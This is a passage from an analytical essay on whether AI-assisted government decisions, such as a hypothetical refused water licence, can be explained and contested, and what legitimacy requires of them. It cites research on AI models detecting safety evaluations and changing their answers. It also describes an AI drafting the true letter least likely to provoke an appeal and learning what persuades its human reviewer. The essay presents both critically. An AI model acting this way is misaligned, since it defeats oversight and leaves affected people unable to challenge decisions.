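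Suppose a judge thinks the law probably favours a landlord, but evicting the tenant would be a terrible injustice if she is wrong, whereas wrongly sparing him would do the landlord very little harm. It might be rational for her to rule for the tenant. In her written opinion, though, she will probably argue that the law favours him and leave out the weighing of risks that led to her ruling. Cox argues that judges who respond rationally to this kind of uncertainty generally won't give an "aligned" explanation, in which the reasons that justify the decision are also the ones that produced it. If conscientious judges don't give aligned explanations, a machine's failure to give them is a poor argument for preferring judges.

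That is a fair point about motivating reasons, but the judge and the planner still differ. The landlord's lawyer can read the judge's opinion and attack its argument, whatever led the judge to write it. The forecast comes with no argument that a lawyer or a hydrologist could attack. Cox calls a system "inscrutable" when people can't tell what produced its output, and "nonintuitive" when they can tell but can't see why that would justify the result. An unaligned judicial opinion at least offers a justification that people can assess.

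The weakness of the Better Decision Argument is that it assumes somebody knows what "better" means. A river gauge can show which forecast was better, but not whether the river's share should be 30 units or 25. Engineers who need a target for the planner might simply pick one. Cox argues that this is a mistake, partly because it ignores how much harm a wrong choice could do. A planner instructed to always protect 30 units might do so even in a year when that ruined every farm on the river.

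For Cox, the important question is whether people should settle such uncertainties once for a whole class of cases, or case by case. Self-driving cars probably need general rules because there is no time to deliberate in a crash, whereas courts exist partly to decide hard cases one at a time. Cox offers no general answer. The water authority could set the river's share for the season and let officials reconsider it in cases of hardship. People would then have made both decisions and could explain them.

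### The dispute over legitimacy

Even if the planner makes no mistakes, its targets are sensible, and everyone it refuses gets a courteous letter, someone could still ask what gives it, or the authority behind it, the right to decide who gets water. This is a question about legitimacy, and philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy depends on people understanding the reasons for official decisions.

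In his lecture *Small Things Like Reasons are Put in a Jar* (2001), which Sarid and Ben-Zvi quote, Mashaw described the history of American administrative law as "the progressive submission of power to reason". In his later article, he says the most fundamental function of giving reasons is to create democratic governance. It is hard to see how reasons could constrain power if only the planner can assess them.

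The American political philosopher John Rawls made a related demand. He held that political power is legitimate only when its holders exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. He also held that those in power must be able to justify their use of it through "public reason", in terms accessible to all citizens. The farmer doesn't have to agree with the refusal, but she must be able to assess the justification for it.

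Rost argues that incomprehensible reasoning fails this test because citizens can't judge whether reasonable people could accept a justification they can't fully assess. It fails even if the system is well aligned, meaning that it is trying to do the job people gave it, because good intentions don't make its reasoning easier to follow. By contrast, a diligent reader could follow a judge's difficult 200-page opinion because she and the judge have the same kind of mind. Rost expects a superintelligent authority's reasoning to normally be incomprehensible.

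Rost considers the objection that this result is rigged, because theories built for human democracies are bound to rule out a nonhuman authority. He replies that his tests don't rule out everything. For example, central banks largely pass his accountability test, even though most citizens couldn't explain how a bank sets interest rates.

Another possible objection is that Rawls's principle concerns constitutional essentials, and a water licence is far from being one. Citizens might endorse a law that tells the authority to use the best available forecast without asking to assess each forecast, just as people plan beach trips around tide tables they couldn't calculate. This objection has some force for the forecast, although other people can calculate the tides and would notice if the tables were wrong. It has much less force for the river's 30 units, because that number depends on whose interests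 come first, and citizens can reasonably expect a justification for it that they can assess.

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, had a less demanding view, the "service conception", on which an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. The farmers along the river all have good reason not to drain it, but none of them knows how much the others will take. If they would protect the river more reliably by obeying the planner than by using their own judgement, the planner could have legitimate authority over them even though they don't understand its forecast. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for a superintelligent authority. But people still need some way to tell whether obeying the authority helps them. That gets harder if the planner's decisions change the river and the planner can also influence the figures the farmers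 use to judge it.

David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the idea that superior knowledge automatically gives someone the right to rule. A doctor may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but she can't order him to eat it. Rost sees this distinction at work in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a proprietary risk score when sentencing offenders but not to let it determine the sentence. That compromise depends on judges being able to form their own view of the defendant. If a water official can't form her own view of next month's flow, an AI planner that is officially her adviser may in practice be her boss. Explaining the forecast wouldn't meet Estlund's objection, because even if a farmer could follow the planner's every step, somebody would still have to give the planner the right to decide.

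Lazar (2022) connects that right to explanations in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. He assumes the right comes from democratic authorisation, and argues that authorisation doesn't work in secret. He imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record of the choice. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter, she can't show that she is a real constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority over him.

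In Lazar's view, the state therefore owes explanations mainly to the political community, of which the person affected is only one member. An explanation is good enough if a reasonably competent citizen could use it to determine whether officials had the right to act and acted properly. Citizens can find out which rules a system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike and who authorised it, all without following its calculations. His example is "Robodebt", an Australian system that sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. An explanation of its decisions revealed that it averaged people's income over time, a rule it should not have applied. A citizen doesn't need to know programming to see why it is wrong to average the income of someone who worked for half the year.

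The water authority could meet much of this standard without explaining the forecast. But Lazar thinks a community loses something when it relies on models it can't understand. He compares such a community to a person who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. She is less in control of her life than someone who makes the same choices and knows why they are right.

Lazar also considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most people would choose a medicine that works over one that doctors can explain. He replies that researchers can test medicines in controlled trials, and that patients usually have good grounds to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. Governments often use algorithms where none of this is true. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because of a prediction that he would be arrested again, nobody will find out whether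 the prediction was right. The water forecast is closer to the medicine, because a gauge will show how much water came down the river.

### When unexplained decisions accumulate

Sarid and Ben-Zvi worry about the cumulative effect of unexplained decisions, even if a single unexplained refusal may matter little to anyone except the applicant. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of "disenchantment", the long process by which people came to believe that they could find out how the world worked if they wanted to, even if most never tried. Government by officials with rules and expertise was part of that process. If more and more official decisions rested on predictions that nobody could explain, the explainable part of public life would shrink.

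Sarid and Ben-Zvi call this "the re-enchantment of the artificial". The mystery would come from an excess of calculation rather than from magic. People who lost a benefit or a visa might come to see the loss as bad luck. Some people already describe themselves as "blessed by the algorithm" when a website treats them well.

The evidence that this is happening is thin, and Sarid and Ben-Zvi present it as a danger rather than a prediction. They can't say how many inscrutable decisions it would take. They also concede that more accurate and efficient public services are possibly, or even likely, worth it, as long as society makes the choice consciously. Avoiding re-enchantment requires only that someone could understand each decision, even if hardly anybody does. If one hydrologist could master the forecast in ten years, it would still belong to a world that people can explain.

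They also cite research that links people's acceptance of official decisions to how fair they think the procedure was. That research doesn't establish whether giving reasons makes people more willing to accept a decision. Even if it did, acceptance would be a poor test of whether an authority has met its duty, because the farmer might be more content with a fluent letter full of invented reasons than with an honest admission that nobody could follow the forecast.

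### The purposes compared

The table sets out who has to understand what for each purpose, with the different accounts of legitimacy on separate rows.

| Purpose | What someone must understand | Who | In the water case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting the decision | What it rests on, and enough about each part to test it | The person affected for the first, her advisers for the second | She knows the forecast decided it, but can't hire anyone who can follow it |
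| Finding errors | The rule and the considerations; the facts only well enough to test them | A judge, with expert help | A test could expose a bad forecast without explaining it |
| Planning another application | What would have changed the outcome | The person affected | A request for 10 units would have succeeded |
| Making the decision-maker think | Its own reasoning | The decision-maker | An official can think through the 30 units but not the forecast |
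| Committing the authority to consistency | The stated reason and later decisions | Anyone who compares them | The golf course shouldn't get the river's water |
| Respecting the person | Why the state decided against her in particular | The person affected, with help if she needs it | The letter can explain everything except the forecast |
| Legitimacy, for Rawls as Rost applies him | The justification, well enough to assess it | Any reasonable citizen | Possible for the 30 units, not for the forecast |
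| Legitimacy, for Raz | Whether obeying helps, but not the reasoning | The people under the authority | Farmers must be able to tell whether the planner protects the river |
| Legitimacy, for Estlund | What gives the authority its right to decide, beyond its expertise | Citizens | Accurate forecasts don't settle it |
| Legitimacy, for Lazar | The rules, the evidence and who authorised the system | Any reasonably competent citizen | Mostly possible without explaining the forecast |
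| Keeping public life explainable | The reasoning, at least in principle | Some human being | The forecast fails |

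## Finding which part of the reasoning humans cannot follow

No hydrologist can follow the planner's forecast, but people can fail to follow a system's reasoning for several reasons. The system's owner may be keeping the reasoning secret. The reasoning may be a mass of numbers that nobody has the tools to read, or a readable argument that would take a lifetime to finish. It may use an idea that no human has had yet, or one that no human could ever grasp. An authority needs to know which of these problems it is dealing with, because a court can end secrecy by ordering a company to disclose its method, but disclosure doesn't make the method understandable.

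### Five obstacles

| Obstacle | How to test for it | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning is secret | Give independent experts full access and see whether they can follow it | Disclosure, in confidence if necessary |
| Nobody has the tools to read it | Try the best tools available, and see whether what they find predicts how the system behaves | Better tools, or a system built to be readable |
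| It is too long | Give experts sample passages; if they can follow each one, the trouble is length | More time, a team of readers, or a shorter version |
| It uses concepts that humans lack but could learn | Teach the concepts to experts, then test them on new cases | Training, and perhaps new vocabulary |
| It uses concepts that no human could learn | No test can confirm this, but repeated failure to teach them is evidence for it | Nothing; the authority needs a substitute for understanding, or a simpler system |

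Reasoning is opaque when it is secret or when people lack the tools to inspect it, and incomprehensible when it depends on concepts no human could learn. Long arguments and unfamiliar concepts are harder to classify, because they seem incomprehensible until somebody shortens the argument or learns the concepts.

Testing for secrecy first makes sense because secrecy can hide all the other obstacles. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, sorts cases of opacity by whether disclosure would cure them. His clearest example of secrecy is COMPAS, the proprietary risk score in the *Loomis* case. Anyone with statistical training could assess it if the company gave them access, and it predicts reoffending hardly better than untrained volunteers do. A defendant would have good reason not to believe a prosecutor who said the score was too complicated to explain.

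Rost thinks disclosure helps much less when a system reacts to being examined. He cites research in which leading AI models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy and adjusted their answers. Such behaviour makes it harder to find which part of the reasoning humans cannot follow, because some of the tests need the system's help. If a planner taught its concepts badly, hydrologists might fail to learn them, and the authority might wrongly conclude that humans could not learn them.

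Claims about length need checking too. Alpöge first said a written version of his Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore reports that Alpöge later called this a joke, and that the real figure, 60,000 pages, came out only then.

### Yampolskiy's argument that some decisions can't be explained

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no diagnosis will help with some of a superintelligent system's decisions. He defines unexplainability as a limit on the explanations a system can offer, since certain decisions cannot be explained in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". He uses incomprehensibility for a limit on the people receiving the explanations. For certain decisions, no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

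Yampolskiy's main argument is a dilemma. A large neural network's decision can depend on billions of numbers. An explanation that reports all of them is accurate, but nobody learns anything from it because it is just a copy of the network. One that omits most of them is easier to follow but no longer accurate. He imagines a mortgage lender whose system looks at 100 facts about each applicant. If the lender mentions only the most important one or two, it misdescribes the decision, because the other facts also contributed and the system might have decided differently without them.

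The dilemma depends on the questionable assumption that an explanation must be inaccurate if it leaves something out. Suppose a mortgage applicant has no income, and the system would have rejected her whatever the other 99 facts were. "You have no income" is then a good explanation of the rejection. If instead all 100 facts had each pushed the result slightly one way or the other, citing any two of them would mislead her. The dilemma arises only in the second case, and nobody can tell which kind of case they have without looking at the decision itself.

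Yampolskiy's standard is also far higher than the law's, since courts accept reasons that leave out minor considerations.

He supports the dilemma with two mathematical arguments. One compares explaining to compressing a file, since a useful explanation must be shorter than the full model without losing anything relevant. No method can shorten every file without loss, because there are 2^N binary strings of length N and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones. For example, there are eight strings of three digits but only seven shorter strings (counting the empty one), so at least one of the eight cannot be shortened. This doesn't prove that a river forecast cannot be shortened. Rivers follow physical laws, and data with regularities can usually be compressed. A shorter description is also not necessarily clearer. Yampolskiy himself quotes researchers who point out that measuring complexity by description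 length captures the amount of information, not how hard it is to understand.

The other argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements. Yampolskiy treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as proofs, and infers that some decisions have no explanation. But the theorem is about statements a system can't prove, and the planner reached its forecast by some series of steps. Yampolskiy treats turning decisions into conjectures only as a useful tool, and doesn't claim that it preserves their meaning.

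Neither argument shows that human minds are too weak. To support that claim, Yampolskiy assumes that every concept takes some minimum intelligence to understand. He predicts a barrier at concepts that would need an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever tested that high. The assumption is plausible as a rough picture, since a dog can't learn calculus however long it is taught. But IQ scores rank people against one another, and nobody knows how to work out the IQ that a concept requires.

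*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of things that AI supposedly can't do or that people supposedly can't do with it. It sorts them by what causes the limit: deduction, induction, trade-offs between goals, a lack of time or memory, or data that several different causes could have produced. It also records whether anyone has proved each claim. It marks Gödel's theorem as proved, but marks unexplainability and incomprehensibility, which Yampolskiy had claimed two years earlier, as unproved, along with the claim that some proofs are too long for people to survey.

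The survey objects that both of Yampolskiy's claims equate explanations with proofs. The claims also leave open what to measure accuracy against and define understanding only vaguely, as checking a proof. A related theorem by Arthur Charlesworth does count as proved, but it defines comprehending software as producing correct proofs about it, which isn't what a farmer means by understanding a letter. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that researchers don't seem to have measured the limits of human comprehension well. An authority therefore can't excuse itself by citing a theorem and would have to tell the court what it had tried.

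### Cutting an argument into small steps

An optimist could reply that no valid argument is beyond humans, because any argument can be cut into steps so small that anybody can check them. Mathematicians have good reason to think so. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe the standard view that an ordinary proof can in principle be turned into a formal one, which spells out every definition and inference. A machine can then check it without understanding anything.

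The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof consists of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of code. He ran four checks on it, one of them with a second, independently written checking program, and found no errors. A person could in principle check it by hand, but at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, this would take about 24 years.

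She still might not know why the hypothesis is true. Someone could compare two copies of a photograph one dot at a time, through a hole in a card, and certify that they match without noticing that they show a horse. To understand an argument, a person also needs to see which steps are essential, what would happen if an assumption changed, and where else the idea might apply.

Mathematicians are beginning to get that kind of understanding. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of several AI models, that aims at the style of classical number theory. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions but proves none of them outright. A shortened version of the formal proof followed on 25 November. On 2 December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, presented a short derivation that builds on these efforts but does not derive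 one essential bound. A human mathematician had published a rival proof early, but readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

People can now follow much of the Riemann proof, but the hardest part exists only as code. The proof seems more likely to be too long than to be beyond human comprehension, although nobody can be sure until someone finishes a readable version.

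The planner's forecast has a further problem because it generalizes from past data rather than proving its conclusion. A valid proof with true premises must have a true conclusion, but even a complete record of past rainfall and river levels can't guarantee how much water will come down the river tomorrow. Brcic and Yampolskiy class limits of this kind under induction. Many different models can fit the same finite data, and averaged over all possible problems, no method of learning from data beats any other. A method does well only if its built-in assumptions suit the problem.

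A clerk could therefore check every multiplication in the planner's working and confirm that it had correctly calculated 100 units from its numbers, but not that the river will supply that much. The farmer's own hydrologist also has to go beyond his data to make a forecast. But he can name the assumption he relies on, perhaps that the snow in the hills will melt at its usual rate, and someone else can check it by observing the snow.

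### Teaching grandmasters what a machine learned

If the planner relies on a concept that hydrologists lack, they may still be able to learn it. One of the few attempts to teach experts something a machine had discovered was in chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Yet researchers could identify many familiar human concepts in its trained network, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*.

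In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that were unfamiliar to humans. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and searched for patterns in the network's activity that distinguished the two. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and kept it only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. The first requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2%.

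Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, but by different amounts. One went from none out of 12 to five out of 12, and another from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

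Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is so small. They also concede that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves in general. A comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions might have settled this, but the study had none. The researchers had also filtered the concepts for teachability, so the results can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Many of the rejected concepts were probably familiar or useless, but some may have been too hard.

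An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a concept that one grandmaster apparently failed to learn: playing for space despite having fewer pieces. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson. In a new puzzle afterwards, the player rejected AlphaZero's move because of a possible reply, but AlphaZero's analysis had an answer to that reply. The concept may be inherently difficult, or the player may have needed more examples. Four puzzles per concept at each stage are too few to tell which.

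Even the successful lessons didn't produce anything like a statement of reasons. The grandmasters learned from examples, and Schut and colleagues say it is difficult to name the concepts without oversimplifying them. If hydrologists learned the planner's concept this way, they could tell a court whether the forecast looked right to them, but the authority might still be unable to put the reasons into words in its letter.

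### Later studies of learning from machines

Some researchers propose testing people's understanding of a machine's concept by asking them to use it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests checking whether scientists taught by an AI can solve problems they couldn't solve before. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person can predict how the machine would apply the concept to new examples. For example, a hydrologist could look at readings from a day she hadn't studied and predict whether the planner would raise or lower its forecast.

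Asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for testing them. In a study for *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people trained on electrical circuits and then took tests in two related subjects. Some worked alone, some had explanations written by AI, and some had short ones written by experts. The AI explanations got higher ratings for quality but didn't help. The experts' explanations helped people who started with better scores.

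Another experiment tested whether people could pass on what they learned from a machine. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people played a game in which the best strategy was to accept three early losses to reach much bigger gains. In groups without machines, only one of 600 players discovered this strategy. In 15 other groups, three machine players joined only the first generation, and each later generation could learn by watching players from the one before. In nine of these groups, people were still using the strategy in the last generation. Across all 15, about 30% to 50% of the players in each later generation described it in their own words.

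This result is more encouraging than the chess study, because the players could state what they had learned. But losing a little now to win more later is a simple idea, and the researchers designed the game around a strategy people could learn. In their pilot experiments, strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves were too complex for people to learn and pass on.

Brinkmann and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, as a system whose discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions. Scientists can compare its predictions with measurements, but they haven't learned to make such predictions themselves. The planner's forecast may well be closer to AlphaFold than to the game.

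### Experts whom judges can't follow

Courts already rely on experts whose reasoning judges can't follow. A judge who knows nothing about genetics will listen to a geneticist explain a DNA match, so it may seem inconsistent to refuse the same trust to an AI planner with a better record than any hydrologist.

Other geneticists, however, can check the first one's work. The defendant can hire her own geneticist, who might rerun the test and find that the laboratory had contaminated the sample. The judge doesn't need to follow all the details, because experts who can follow them are available to disagree in front of her. De Toffoli and Duede describe something similar in mathematics. Mathematicians constantly trust results from outside their fields, but in principle any of them could check a proof without trusting anyone.

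Yampolskiy quotes the writer David Weinberger, who says that people can't understand a machine's models, but not in "the way a lay person can't fathom a string theorist's ideas". Weinberger calls the machine's way of justifying its conclusions alien. That seems too sweeping, given how many human concepts researchers found in AlphaZero. But he is right that a string theorist has colleagues who can tell when she is talking nonsense, and perhaps no human can do that for the planner.

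Human experts can't always explain their judgements either. Yampolskiy points out that most people can't say how they recognise a face, and a riverkeeper with forty years' experience might sense a flood coming without knowing why. But even if her judgement can't be put into words, other riverkeepers can look at the same water, judge for themselves and say whether they agree.

The farmer could ask a second superintelligent system for a rival forecast, which would at least give her an expert of equal ability. But if the two systems disagreed, no human could tell the judge which was wrong. They might also agree only because their developers had trained them on the same data.

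How well the comparison with experts holds therefore depends on why humans cannot follow the planner's reasoning. If the reasoning is only secret or too long, human experts could check it once they had access or enough time, and a judge could treat it much like other expert evidence. If it depends on concepts that hydrologists could learn, the court would first need hydrologists who had learned them. The comparison fails completely only if no human could learn the concepts.

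### The three parts of the refusal

The river's share of 30 units is not hard to understand. If an official chose it without recording why, the authority can ask her. If the planner chose it, the authority may lack the tools to find out why, but officials can make that choice themselves.

For the schedule, the obstacle is mostly length. A clerk can check it against each of the 400 requirements, though this might take a few days. Nobody can follow the search that produced it, since the planner may have tried billions of arrangements before finding one that worked. The farmer has little use for that history, so an explanation of the schedule doesn't have to include it.

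The forecast is the hard part to follow, even though the authority has published the planner's working. Suppose the best available tools reveal nothing useful in it, and hydrologists can't follow even a single page, so the trouble isn't just length. The authority has some of them study the planner's forecasts for a season, but they predict its output on new days no better than before. It can then truthfully tell the farmer that experts tried to learn how the forecast works and failed, but not that no human ever could, because someone might succeed next year with better lessons.

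The authority could also switch to a simpler model that hydrologists understand. Yampolskiy opposes restricting systems to decisions they can explain, because these won't always be the best decisions and worse ones may be dangerous. How much the switch would help the farmer depends on how much accuracy it loses. Suppose the planner's forecasts are typically off by two units and the simpler model's by eight. Experts could explain the simpler model's forecast, but because her licence failed by five units, the forecast would be too imprecise to show whether there was enough water for her farm.

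## Writing simplified reasons that people can understand

The authority could send the farmer a short, plain letter that leaves out most of the planner's reasoning. Simplified reasons are the easiest substitute to produce, and human officials write them every day. They work well if they include whatever the farmer would need to dispute the refusal. But a letter can be entirely true and still give her nothing to dispute, and she may be perfectly satisfied with it.

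### Four forms of simplified reasons

An authority can list the main factors behind a decision. US credit law has long required lenders to give "principal reasons" of this kind. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), by Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, compares them with newer ways of explaining AI decisions. The water authority might tell the farmer that the main factors were a low forecast and a large request. She could reply that her request wasn't large, but she wouldn't know how much each factor mattered.

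A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as a request for 10 units instead of 15. The CJEU suggested this form in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain that it is appealing because it is easy to produce, most people can understand it, and nobody has to look inside the system. Software searches for the version of the application closest to the original that gets the opposite result.

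The farmer could use a counterfactual to get a better result next time, which Huang and Grote call recourse. She could also use one to demand that the authority reconsider its decision, which they call contestability. The two purposes usually need different counterfactuals. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got him an interview can look for one. If he learns that he would have got the interview had he been white, he can't change that, but he has strong grounds for a complaint.

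The authority could also compare the farm with earlier cases. Suppose it writes that in May, when the forecast was also 100, it refused a vineyard that had asked for 12 units. The farmer can check whether the cases are alike and look for a farm that got water under the same conditions. But the authority picks the cases, and it may leave out one that counts against its decision.

The most traditional form is a legal argument from facts to rule. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) divides it into three parts: the legal basis for the decision, the important facts, and the judgements that connect them. With these, the farmer can argue that the authority applied the wrong rule, got a fact wrong or gave her crop too little weight. But the authority's argument would treat the forecast as one of the facts, so she would learn nothing about where it came from.

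### Holding machines to the human standard

Olsen and colleagues think this kind of legal argument is all the law should require of a machine. Their example is a Danish parent who applies for compensation for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. The council refuses because the illness isn't "serious" in the sense of the statute. The parent wants to know what counts as serious and why this illness doesn't. Olsen and colleagues think she wouldn't learn this from an algorithm's mathematics.

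They conclude that the law should hold machines to the same standard as humans. They compare an official who revises an AI draft to a translator who revises a draft from Google Translate. The translator's readers care about the quality of the final text. A stricter rule for machines would add a new legal requirement and could keep out systems that make decisions faster and better. Under the human standard, the authority also stays responsible for the decision and has to answer questions about it in ordinary language.

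AI could even do some of this better than people. Caputo suggests that it could tell each person who loses a case what evidence she would need to win an appeal. Agencies can do a little of this with form letters, but AI would make it much cheaper.

However, the human standard is more demanding than it sounds. Olsen and colleagues have in mind a system that drafts decisions from past cases, so a caseworker could have written any sentence in the draft herself. If the parent disputes the finding that the child's illness isn't serious, another doctor can examine the child. A human hydrologist could likewise defend a forecast by naming what he relied on, but nobody at the authority could do that for the planner's forecast. Under the human standard, then, the authority doesn't have to describe the planner's circuits, but it may still have to explain the forecast.

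### The administrative Turing test

To find out whether a machine meets the human standard, Olsen and colleagues propose an "administrative Turing test". They adapt it from the computer scientist Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that a machine could show it was able to think if a judge exchanging typed messages with it couldn't tell it from a person. The administrative version would run continuously inside a public office:

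1. The office sets aside a share of its cases, perhaps 10%.
2. A caseworker and the algorithm each draft a decision, with reasons, for the same case. Both use a standard format so that their style doesn't give them away.
3. Another caseworker reads both drafts without knowing who wrote which. She picks the one that is more convincing and explains the decision better to the citizen, then finalises and signs it.
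4. The office feeds the signed decision back to the algorithm as training material.

The algorithm is fed decisions that people have reviewed so that it stays up to date. If it learned only from its own drafts, or stopped learning after its initial training, it would repeat old practice while the world changed. Olsen and colleagues also suggest a simpler arrangement where the algorithm drafts the decisions in 80% of cases and people draft the other 20% from scratch.

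Olsen and colleagues don't make it entirely clear what counts as passing the test. They write that an office should use the algorithm only if a caseworker can't immediately tell its decisions from human ones, but in their procedure the caseworker picks the better draft. An algorithm that wrote much better than her colleagues might fail the first measure and pass the second. Olsen and colleagues also don't say how often the algorithm would have to succeed.

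Passing on either measure would be good evidence that the machine's letters are readable and make sense to an experienced official, but not that their facts are right or that they report what really led to the decision. Suppose the human draft grants the farm its licence because a hydrologist forecasts 105 units, and the machine's draft refuses it because the planner forecasts 100. The caseworker can't assess the planner's forecast, so she may choose the draft that reads better. Her choice then becomes training material, and over time the system could learn what persuades her. This risk is modest with a program that imitates old case files, but much bigger with a system that reasons far better than she does.

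Slosser (2022), one of the test's inventors, later limited it in *Thoughts on the Black Box* to routine work with many similar past cases, such as land use or applications for certain benefits. He accepts that harder decisions may need fuller explanations. He also concedes that letters written by humans are often poor. A typical refusal states the rules and says vaguely that the applicant didn't meet them. A machine that only has to match such letters could entrench this practice.

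### Two letters to the farmer

The authority could send the farmer this letter:

> We have refused your application to take 15 units of water a day. Demand for water from the river exceeds the supply. You are welcome to apply again for a smaller amount.

Every sentence is true, but the farmer can't tell from them that the supply figure is a forecast, that an AI planner made it, or that somebody decided to leave 30 units in the river. She would probably blame the weather. Olsen and colleagues report that in *Hentrich v. France* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights found similar reasons "too summary and general" for Mrs Hentrich to mount a reasoned challenge.

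A fuller letter could still fit on one page. This one assumes that an official chose the river's share:

> We have refused your application to take 15 units of water a day. We expect the river to supply 100 units a day. The town must have 60, and we have decided to leave 30 in the river, so your 15 would bring the total to 105. The figure of 100 is a forecast by our AI planner. Neither our staff nor the outside hydrologists we consulted can follow how the planner reached it. Your own hydrologist forecasts 105, which would have been enough for your licence. We can't tell you whether he made a mistake or, if so, where. We used the planner's figure because its forecasts are typically off by only two units. Our river manager chose the 30 units for the river in March because she put the survival of the fish ahead of new irrigation. If she had chosen 25, we would have granted your licence. On today's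 figures we would grant a request for 10 units, but the forecast may be different when you next apply. You can correct any mistake in how we recorded your request, send us new evidence, and ask us within 28 days to review any part of this decision.

This account is still simplified, since it leaves out the planner's working and nearly all of the 400 requirements the schedule had to meet. But the farmer now knows that she could send in her hydrologist's data, ask for the river manager's reasons or settle for 10 units.

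The warning about the next application matters because such advice can go out of date. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out that such advice assumes the system will stay the same and the person can make the suggested change. If the forecast dropped to 92, only two units would be left and a request for 10 would fail. Even if that request succeeded, 10 units might not be enough to keep her crop alive.

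### Choosing the truth least likely to be challenged

The farmer would have got her licence if the forecast had been 105, if the town had needed only 55 units, if the river's share had been 25 or if she had asked for 10. All four counterfactuals are true, and each involves a change of five units, so a rule that the authority must report the smallest change wouldn't settle which one to give her. But citing the river's share would direct her attention to an official's debatable choice, whereas citing the size of her request would direct it to her own decision.

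An authority that wanted to avoid trouble would tell her about her request. *Explanation Hacking* (2024), by Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, warns about this sort of problem, and Huang and Grote use its title for the practice of picking whichever explanations suit the decision-maker. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note that different methods can explain the same decision differently, which gives the decision-maker many explanations to pick from.

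A capable AI system could do this far more precisely than a press office. It could draft every true letter that the law allows, predict from past cases how likely this farmer is to appeal after reading each one, and send the one least likely to lead to an appeal. It might predict a 30% chance of an appeal if she reads about the river's share and 5% if she reads only about her request. The system might do this without being told to hide anything, if it were instructed to reduce complaints or trained on letters that readers had rated highly. A judge who checked the letter line by line would find nothing false and would never see the rejected drafts.

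Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that explanations should aim at understanding instead. Huang and Grote doubt that this is enough for someone who wants to contest a decision. Even if a job applicant's race wasn't the primary reason for his rejection, he has grounds to complain if he would have got the job had he been of another race. Likewise, the low forecast may be the best short explanation of why the farmer was refused, but she should still be told about the 30 units.

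### How people respond to explanations

Experiments suggest that even poor explanations make people more content with decisions that go against them. In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced a study in which 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 for those who read how the AI worked and 4.33 for those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22. Feeling respected by the court accounted for most of the link between explanations and trust.

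The researchers present this as good news for courts, and it may be, since pointless appeals waste time and money. But an explanation of how an AI works doesn't show whether the ruling was right, and it reduced the wish to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the result. That is a benefit only if the people who give up had weak grounds for appeal. A more telling experiment would give half the participants a mistaken ruling and see whether a good explanation made those people more likely to appeal.

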